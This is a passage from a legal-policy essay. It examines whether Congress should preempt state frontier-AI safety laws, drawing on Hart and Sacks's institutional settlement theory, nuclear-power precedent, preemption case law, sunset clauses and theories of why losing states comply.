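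Most of this would begin 18 months after enactment. If the bill had a ceiling like the July FRONTIER Act's, the states would spend that time waiting for the federal regime to take effect. With a floor, their own laws would apply in the meantime and would remain available if Congress failed to fund the evaluators. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican and one of the sponsors, stressed in the announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs that her state could still set its own safeguards.

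But a floor is not always the better choice. The MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a developer released an advanced model. Under a pure floor, Illinois could create its own approval process and reject a model that federal testers had passed. The developer would then have to keep the model out of Illinois or change it for everyone. If ten states did the same, the most cautious of them could end up setting the rules for the rest. Those states would also be second-guessing tests that depend on secret information they don't have.

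All three tests could favor a ceiling here. Congress would have decided that a federal office must judge each model, the office would have better means of judging than any state, and it could reconsider when new evidence appeared. But the case for a ceiling is strong only for the decision to allow or refuse a release. It does not support stopping a state from asking what the developer did about the risks, or from compensating people harmed by an approved model.

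### Nuclear power as a model

Congress divided authority over nuclear power in much this way. In 1954 it allowed private companies to build reactors under federal licenses. A 1959 amendment let states take over regulation of some less dangerous materials, such as those used in hospitals, but kept reactors under federal control. It also preserved the states' power to regulate "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards". A state therefore can't overrule the federal government on whether a reactor is safe, but it can decide that it doesn't need the electricity or that the plant would cost too much.

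Minnesota tested the arrangement early, when it tried to impose much tighter limits on radioactive releases from a plant at Monticello than the federal regulator had set. A federal appeals court ruled against the state in 1971, and the Supreme Court affirmed the next year. Minnesota accepted the ruling. In the Clean Air Act amendments of 1977, Congress gave states back some of this power by letting them set stricter limits on radioactive air pollution.

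States kept their injury law too. Karen Silkwood, who worked at a plutonium plant in Oklahoma, was contaminated in 1974. Her estate sued, and a jury awarded $10 million in punitive damages. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court held five to four that federal control of nuclear safety did not bar the award. As the dissenters pointed out, a punitive award of that size pushes a company toward more safety than its federal regulator demands. But the majority thought Congress had accepted some such tension when it chose to leave victims their remedies under state law.

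A frontier AI statute of this kind would make the federal testers' decision final on whether a developer may release a model. States would still decide whether their agencies should buy the model, how employers and doctors may use it, and who pays when it hurts someone. The statute could let both federal and state governments require publication and incident reporting.

Congress should not copy the nuclear scheme's reliance on a state's reasons for acting. California's moratorium on new plants survived on economic grounds, but a legislature that fears radiation can say it is concerned about costs. In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), six justices let Virginia's ban on uranium mining stand, and three of the six objected to examining the legislators' motives at all. An AI statute would be easier to apply if it divided authority by activity, such as training, release and use, rather than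 by whether a state acted for safety or for some other reason.

The analogy has limits. A reactor stays in one place and does one job, so building it is easy to distinguish from using its electricity. Companies keep changing frontier models after release, and customers adapt them for their own purposes. A federal decision to allow a release would therefore have to specify which version of the model it covered and which later changes required another review.

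### Bullock's drafting advice

Bullock's main proposal is that preemption should match federal policy in scope. If Congress required frontier developers to publish safety information and protected their whistleblowers, it could displace the parts of SB 53 on those two subjects. It would have no reason to displace state laws on self-driving cars. A more comprehensive federal scheme could justify broader preemption.

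Bullock adds that Congress should preempt narrow categories of state law that it already understands, and should bar regulation at both levels only when it has judged that neither government should regulate. It should also leave room to revise the division of authority later. These points largely agree with the decision and revision tests, although Bullock derives them from the history of airplanes, electricity and other technologies and doesn't mention Hart and Sacks. Bullock says less about whether the federal body will have the means to do its work.

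One of Bullock's own examples shows that the matching rule is harder to follow than it sounds. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, proposed a federal transparency law slightly stronger than the states' laws. In exchange, Congress would preempt state laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates and "mental health". Bullock praises the proposal for naming its categories, though he finds the last one too broad. But a duty to publish safety plans does not settle whether a landlord may use software to set rents. The trade might be good politics, because each side gets something it wants. To pass the decision test, Congress would also have to decide that states should not regulate algorithmic pricing, and defend that decision on its merits.

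The best objection to Bullock's patience is that bad state rules can become harder to change while Congress waits. Companies build their procedures around a rule, consultants and officials come to depend on it for work, and other legislatures copy it because it already exists. For example, American states began licensing doctors separately in the nineteenth century. Few people designing a telemedicine system today would choose that arrangement, but a doctor who treats a patient in another state by video usually still needs that state's permission.

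The figure of 10²⁶ operations may already be an example in frontier AI. It appeared in a 2023 presidential order on AI, and the three state laws and the July FRONTIER Act all adopted it. Developers have since found ways to get more capability from less computing, but legislators keep using the number, partly because others do.

Bullock concedes the risk, but federal rules also become entrenched, and are harder to escape. Colorado replaced its algorithmic discrimination law before it took effect, whereas the airline preemption clause has lasted since 1978. The July bill would entrench the 10²⁶ threshold further by letting officials raise it but not lower it. No state rule can be legally entrenched against Congress, which can displace it whenever it has the votes. The risk of entrenchment is therefore a good reason to watch state laws closely and act early against a bad one, but it does not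 justify enacting a broad ceiling before anyone knows which rules are bad.

### What a sunset clause changes

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless Congress renews it. This changes who has to persuade Congress, though not whether preemption is right. To remove a ceiling with no expiry date, the states need a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. If the ceiling expires after three years, its supporters need the same votes and signature to keep it. Putting the burden on supporters is reasonable because they should be able to show by then what the federal rules have achieved.

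The right length for a preemption period depends on how quickly the facts change. Bullock suggests two years for AI and thinks even three may be too long, since OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT three years before the article appeared. But two years may be too short, because a federal office might spend most of that time hiring staff and writing regulations. Under the SAFE AI Act's timetable, two years of preemption from enactment would leave only six months of experience with most of the federal rules. Congress could solve this by starting the preemption period when the federal duties begin and leaving the state laws in force until then.

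An expiry date doesn't guarantee that preemption will expire. In 1998 Congress imposed a three-year ban on state taxes on internet access, then kept extending it and made it permanent in 2016. By the revision test the sunset served its purpose even though the ban became permanent, whatever one thinks of the tax policy. Congress had to vote on each extension, and by then businesses and states could see what the ban did in practice. Congress also let some states keep their existing taxes until 2020.

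### What losing states may still do

If a valid federal statute preempts a state's frontier law, the state may still lobby Congress to repeal or amend the statute. It may also ask a court whether the statute covers its law, and the phrase "new substantive obligations" in the July bill would leave much room for dispute. Hart and Sacks would regard both as proper ways to seek change. If the courts finally ruled against the state, it would have to stop enforcing the law even if it thought the judges had misread the statute.

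The state may also refuse to lend its officials to the federal effort. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not make local police check the backgrounds of gun buyers, a limit lawyers call the rule against commandeering. *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) extended the rule to a 1992 federal statute that barred most states from authorizing sports betting, which New Jersey wanted to allow at casinos and racetracks. The Court struck the statute down because Congress may not tell a state legislature what laws to pass or not to pass.

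This does not invalidate all preemption, even though preemption clauses often begin with what "no State" may do. Under *Murphy*, a valid preemption clause regulates private parties, by giving them either duties or a right to be free of certain state rules. The Court's example was the Airline Deregulation Act, which is worded as a command to the states but gives airlines a federal right to set their own prices and routes. The betting statute gave private parties neither duties nor rights, because it left private betting legal under federal law in most cases and controlled what states could authorize.

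A ceiling on frontier AI laws would probably pass this test, because it would give developers a right to operate under federal rules alone. The 2025 moratorium would have been more vulnerable in some applications. If it had stopped a state from limiting how its own welfare office used AI to decide on benefits, it would have controlled how the state runs itself without giving any private company a right. The July bill avoids this problem by preserving state rules on how state governments buy and use AI.

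That exception could help a state whose frontier law had been preempted. California buys a lot of software, and it could decline to buy from developers that won't publish a safety plan. But in *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labor law, because the state was using its purchases to punish them. An explicit exception for purchasing rules would put California in a stronger position, but a court might still object if the state used its contracts to reimpose the entire preempted law.

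The rule against commandeering also explains why the federal bills let state attorneys general take part instead of requiring them to. Under both the June draft and the July bill, attorneys general could opt in to receive federal reports. A state that opposed preemption could decline and leave the work to the federal government, or it could accept and use the information to look for violations of its laws that were still in force.

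California's SB 53 already lets a developer report under a federal standard instead of the law's own. The state's Office of Emergency Services must first designate the federal law, regulation or guidance document that contains the standard, and the developer must tell the office that it intends to comply. A developer that then breaks the federal standard also violates SB 53.

The arrangement covers only incident reports. A developer would still have to publish the framework SB 53 requires, although it could use one document for both governments. If Congress enacted the June draft's reporting deadlines as a floor, California's office could accept them, since they match the state's deadlines of 15 days and 24 hours. New York could keep its 72-hour rule, and developers would also send the report that rule requires.

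## Where the principle fits American federalism badly

When a state keeps a rule stricter than the federal floor, developers must follow two duly made decisions on the same question. Hart and Sacks's account of institutions offers little help here, because it mostly concerns how to divide work among bodies that do different things.

### Two legislatures with the same job

Kennedy (2021), in *Utopian Rationalism in American Legal Thought*, a critique that dates from 1970, finds three reasons in *The Legal Process* for keeping the work of courts and legislatures apart. First, disputes tend to be either about what existing law requires or about whether the law should change. Second, these disputes need different skills, since a judge reasons from settled premises while a legislator has to sense what many groups want and build a compromise. Third, different controls keep judges and legislators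 honest, such as appeals for judges and elections for legislators.

None of these reasons distinguishes the California legislature from Congress. Members of both change the law, bargain with one another and face the voters. Hart and Sacks can explain why a court should stay out of a question it is the wrong body to answer, but not why a state legislature should stay out of one that Congress would handle better.

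American law often lets the state and national governments both decide the same matter. Terance Gamble pleaded guilty in Alabama to possessing a gun after a robbery conviction, and federal prosecutors then charged him over the same gun. In *Gamble v. United States* (2019), the Supreme Court allowed the second prosecution because Alabama and the United States are separate sovereigns, each with its own law to enforce. Rubin (2015), in *Federalism as a Problem of Governance, Not of Doctrinal Warfare*, calls the constant interaction between national and state governments an "irrefutable reality" and welcomes the growing number of scholars who study it.

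A defender of Hart and Sacks can reply that institutions differ in more than function. Congress has jurisdiction over everyone in the United States whom a frontier model affects, and federal testers have secret information that state officials don't. We can still compare federal and state institutions task by task, so the premise that federal institutions are better suited holds for some tasks.

But comparing the institutions no longer shows that the weaker one should stop deciding. If Congress required an audit every two years and Illinois required one every year, a developer that hired an auditor each year would comply with both. A supporter of preemption has to show that adding a state decision to the federal one does some harm of its own. This is easiest to show for decisions about release, because one state's refusal can defeat a federal approval.

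### Power that states don't have to earn

Hart and Sacks wanted to give power to the institutions that would use it well. The Constitution doesn't require states to show that they would use their power well. Missouri's constitution required most state judges to retire at seventy, and a group of judges argued that this violated the federal Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967. In *Gregory v. Ashcroft* (1991), the Supreme Court let the rule stand.

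In *Gregory v. Ashcroft* (1991), as extracted by Teaching American History, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasons that a state defines itself as a sovereign partly by deciding who may hold office in it. A court should therefore be certain that Congress meant to override such a decision before reading a federal act to do so, and the act in this case was ambiguous about appointed judges. The people of Missouri had decided who could be their judges, and O'Connor wrote, "It is their prerogative as citizens of a sovereign state to do so." The Court did not compare Missouri's knowledge of aging judges with that of Congress.

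O'Connor also listed the advantages of having two levels of government. States can suit their laws to local needs, involve more citizens, try new policies and compete for residents. These are claims about competence, and Hart and Sacks could have made them. But O'Connor thought the main advantage was probably that each level can check abuses by the other. This works only if both have real power, including the power to do things the other dislikes.

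It is hard to say exactly what states are supposed to have kept. In *Printz*, the U.S. Supreme Court called it "a residuary and inviolable sovereignty," but Seidenfeld (2025) points out that the word "sovereignty" has had no consistent meaning since Europeans began using it in the thirteenth century.

Malcolm Feeley and Edward Rubin think that American states no longer have any area of authority that the national government can't take away. Their argument depends on a distinction between federalism, in which each level of government has such an area, and decentralization, in which a central government assigns tasks to serve its own purposes and can take them back. They hold that the United States now has only decentralization. Feeley restates the argument of their joint work in *The Political Theory of Federalism* (2012).

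Their main example is prisons. Until the late 1960s, federal courts treated prison conditions as the states' business. Federal judges then began to order detailed changes in state prisons, and Congress and the executive branch soon followed, all without a constitutional amendment. According to Feeley, officials had found a national consensus about how to run a prison, and it overrode the states' supposed autonomy. Feeley argues that even the death penalty, which sixteen states had abolished by 2012 and thirty-four had not, varies by state only because the country is divided over it, and that if Americans agreed to end it, Congress or the Supreme Court could do so everywhere.

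As a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy explains, Feeley and Rubin think a sensible national government would choose to leave many decisions to the states and so get the benefits of federalism. That is plausible for local variation and experiments but not for O'Connor's check on abuse, because a state is in a poor position to restrain the national government if federal officials can take away its powers whenever they dislike what it does.

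Feeley also goes too far in dismissing the courts' protection of states as trivial. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not make all of a state's Medicaid money depend on whether the state joined an expansion of the program. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), it struck down a central part of the Voting Rights Act, partly because Congress had treated some states differently from others. But Feeley and Rubin are close to right that this protection is trivial when Congress regulates interstate business, which includes frontier AI.

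Hart and Sacks's theory fits the United States better if Feeley and Rubin are right. Kennedy describes Hart and Sacks's system as one that an imagined planner might design, giving each task to whoever would do it best. Such a planner would use decentralization. In O'Connor's view, there was no planner, and the original thirteen states had their own governments before the Constitution existed.

Neither view lets a state block a valid federal ceiling. O'Connor wrote that Congress, acting within its powers, "may impose its will on the states", so her view leaves this part of the preemption argument intact. But under her view, a state's lack of expertise is not a defect in its law. California didn't have to prove that it understood frontier models before it regulated them. Anyone who thinks it regulated them badly can try to persuade Congress or California's voters.

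The strict rule in *Gregory* gives the three frontier laws little extra protection, because O'Connor distinguished decisions about a state's own government from the ordinary subjects that states regulate. It could matter more for other AI laws. Suppose a state amended its constitution to forbid judges from using AI in writing opinions, and a developer claimed that a vaguely worded federal ceiling displaced the amendment. A court following *Gregory* would want much clearer words from Congress.

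### Correction that comes too late

The acceptance claim is that people should live with a bad decision until someone duly changes it. Hart knew that this is a lot to ask if change is impossible. Eskridge and Frickey quote a post-1950 revision of his teaching notes, in which he wrote that a decision's moral claim to acceptance varies with the fairness of the procedure that produced it and of the process for correcting it. He thought law and morals come into direct conflict only when procedures "bar change, or fail to produce it".

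That passage is about fairness, but a fair procedure can still be too slow. The House draft that led to the FRONTIER Act appeared on 4 June 2026. By 8 July, Anthropic had withdrawn and restored two models, and OpenAI had given GPT-5.6 a limited release and received approval for a broad one. By early December, no committee had acted on the bill.

Delay matters most when a mistake can't be undone. A bad reporting rule wastes some of developers' staff time until Congress repeals it. But if a company publishes the weights of a model that turns out to help people make pathogens, copies will remain on thousands of computers even if Congress later acts or a sunset clause ends a bad rule.

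This is a serious objection to a mistaken federal ceiling. Suppose Congress set weak federal duties in 2027 and barred stricter state ones. If testers found a new danger in 2028, California could do nothing about it under its own frontier law, and Congress might take another year to act.

The risk of delay is also a serious objection to leaving the problem to the states. The Texas legislature meets in regular session only once every two years. If one careless developer anywhere can cause a catastrophe, every state that has a developer needs to act in time. If there are ten such states and each independently has a 95 percent chance of acting in time, the chance that all ten will is only about 60 percent.

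When both levels regulate, one may catch a danger that the other misses. If a federal office and California each miss one danger in twenty, both will miss only one in 400, as long as their mistakes are independent. In practice they would read many of the same reports and make some of the same mistakes, so both would miss more than that. James Madison made a similar argument about tyranny when he wrote that dividing power between two governments gives the people "a double security", in a passage that O'Connor quotes in *Gregory*.

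Having two governments review models also produces more false alarms. If each wrongly objects to one safe model in twenty, and their errors are again independent, at least one of them will object to almost one safe model in ten. A false alarm does little harm when it leads to another report or a closer audit. It can do a great deal of harm when it stops a release, although a delay can be ended, while publishing a model's weights is permanent.

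Hart and Sacks have a good answer to the complaint that legislatures are slow. A legislature can delegate some decisions instead of making them all itself. Hart thought agencies combined a legislature's ability to gather facts with a court's ability to deal with one problem at a time. Congress could choose a body to make the decisions and let it revise them as AI models change. Hart recommended this approach to intractable questions in his notes, where he wrote that people should first look for "an acceptable procedure for getting acceptable answers".

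Dorf (2003), in *Legal Indeterminacy and Institutional Design*, thinks that Hart and Sacks didn't take this idea far enough. They assumed that an agency or court receives its goals from outside and only has to work out the details. In practice, people often discover what the problem is by working on it. A court charged with reducing nonviolent crime may find that it has to deal with drug addiction, and this may lead the legislature to redefine the task. Similarly, a federal office charged with testing models before release might find that the greater danger comes from models that companies use only internally. It would then need authority over those models, or a quick way to get it.

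The need for speed therefore strengthens the case for a federal office that can act within days. But it supports a ceiling only on subjects where that office can also tighten the federal rule about as quickly as a state could tighten its own. The July version of the FRONTIER Act provided for quick emergency orders against dangerous models. If its disclosure duties had proved too weak, however, states would have had to wait for Congress or federal officials to strengthen them.

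### Companies and foreign governments

When Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public in April 2026, neither Congress nor any state had passed a law requiring it to. Hart and Sacks would have recognized the company as one of society's decision-makers. They called private ordering "the primary process of social adjustment", and Kennedy observes that they treated private parties as the most important lawmaking institutions.

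Their view adds developers as a third possible decision-maker, alongside Congress and the states. If federal law bars the states from regulating and Congress supplies no rule, developers decide, within the limits of general law. A supporter of that outcome has to argue that developers are better suited to decide than state legislatures are. Showing that Congress would be better than either doesn't support the outcome, because Congress isn't deciding.

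Developers know their models best and can change a release plan in an afternoon, but they lose money by waiting, particularly when a rival is about to launch. Private ordering also works best when the people who bear the consequences take part. A railroad and a manufacturer can bargain over who pays for burned goods, but the victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have dealt with the developer. This is a strong reason for some public rule about catastrophic risk, though it doesn't show which government should make it.

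Kennedy complains that Hart and Sacks's analysis of the border between private and public decisions is indeterminate, and frontier AI supports this complaint. People can call the same decisions by AI companies a success or a failure of private ordering, depending on whether they trust the companies. This resembles the objection from hidden values, because that trust or distrust doesn't come from the theory.

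The state laws leave companies a large role, since developers set their own safety standards under SB 53. A federal law of the same kind would leave those choices to the same developers. For this type of rule, the choice between state and federal law matters less than the preemption debate suggests.

Decisions made abroad are harder for either the states or the federal government to control. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model for anyone to download, and no American legislature could have stopped it. Within weeks, Texas and New York barred DeepSeek from government devices, which was about as much as they could easily do. The federal government can also restrict chip exports, limit imports and negotiate with China.

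The principle of institutional settlement doesn't extend to relations between the United States and China. Under the principle, members of a society should accept what their shared procedures produce, but the two countries have few procedures that both accept. They would have to create one by agreement, and U.S. states can't do that because the Constitution forbids them to make treaties.

Federal institutions are much better suited than the states to deal with foreign developers. That is a reason for federal action abroad, and it could justify displacing a state law that interfered with a treaty, but it gives little reason to displace an ordinary state law on domestic companies. Opponents of strict state laws can add that such laws might drive customers to foreign models that no American regulator can inspect. This is a reasonable worry, but a strict act of Congress would carry the same risk,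 so it is a reason for caution at both levels.

### Why losing states accept a decision

Hart and Sacks thought people ought to accept duly made decisions, but they said less about why the losers would do so. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asks why a popular president or a large majority would obey constitutional rules that stand in their way. Courts can't be the whole answer, because we would still need to explain why powerful people obey judges.

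Part of Levinson's answer is coordination. Most people would rather have an accepted way to settle disputes, even one they would have designed differently, than fight over each dispute. Another part is repeated dealing, in which the side that loses today cooperates because it wants others to cooperate when it wins. People also invest in the institutions they have. Lobbyists learn how a committee works, and parties organize around elections, so they resist changes that would waste that effort.

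Levinson suggests that institutions last longer than particular policies because each institution makes many decisions, and nobody can predict them all. For example, a university department split between two schools of thought might never agree on an appointment by open vote. But both sides may defer to an appointments committee, because each expects some of its own candidates to be chosen.

The arrangement fails when one side can see that it will keep losing. For about thirty years after the Missouri Compromise of 1820, Congress kept the number of slave states and free states in the Senate equal, so that each section could block the other. The admission of California as a free state in 1850 upset the balance, and the South had no promising territory left with which to restore it. The settlement broke down within a decade. (It was also a settlement that protected slavery, and enslaved people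 had no part in the procedure. Levinson is explaining why such arrangements last, which is a different question from whether they should.)

Dorf thinks Hart and Sacks underestimated this kind of failure. The civil rights movement exposed grievances that nobody could fix by moving decisions from one existing institution to another, because those institutions had taken part in the oppression. The states' complaints about AI preemption are far less grave, and the states have better ways to pursue them.

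Judging by Levinson's account, California, New York and Illinois would probably comply with a federal ceiling. They depend on federal law for many other things, and control of Congress changes often enough that they can expect to win some later disputes. California's response to a recent defeat supports this prediction. In June 2025 Congress canceled federal waivers that had let the state set stricter rules for car emissions. California disputed whether the decision was duly made, but it did so by suing in federal court, where it argued that Congress had used a procedure that didn't apply to waivers.

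Frontier AI could weaken the incentive to cooperate, because some people expect it to change everything soon. Suppose defying a federal law would gain a state 5 units now but lose it 1 unit of cooperation in every later year. If the state values each year at 90 percent of the year before, the future losses (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on) total 9 units, so the state does better by complying. But an official who thinks only the next three years matter would count just the first three losses, about 2.4 units, and would be tempted to defy the law. The same reasoning could tempt a president to ignore a limit that Congress or a court had set.

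Levinson also doubts that officials care much about protecting their own level of government. Representatives of farm states ask for federal subsidies, and members of Congress often leave divisive moral questions to the states. Politicians mostly want certain policies and support whichever government will deliver them. This weakens Wechsler's hope that the states' representatives would guard state power in Congress, and O'Connor's picture of two governments checking each other. The politics of AI fit Levinson's account rather well. When Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he also called on Congress to pass a similar law.

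If Levinson is right, state officials would readily accept a ceiling that resembled their own laws and would resist a weak one by every lawful means. For Hart and Sacks, officials have the same duty to accept either ceiling, and that duty is enough for the preemption argument. But Congress also needs state officials to cooperate in ways it can't order, such as sharing incident reports. A ceiling that Congress passed without debate would still bind the states, but by the standard in Hart's notes it would have a weaker moral claim to their acceptance, and state officials would probably cooperate less.
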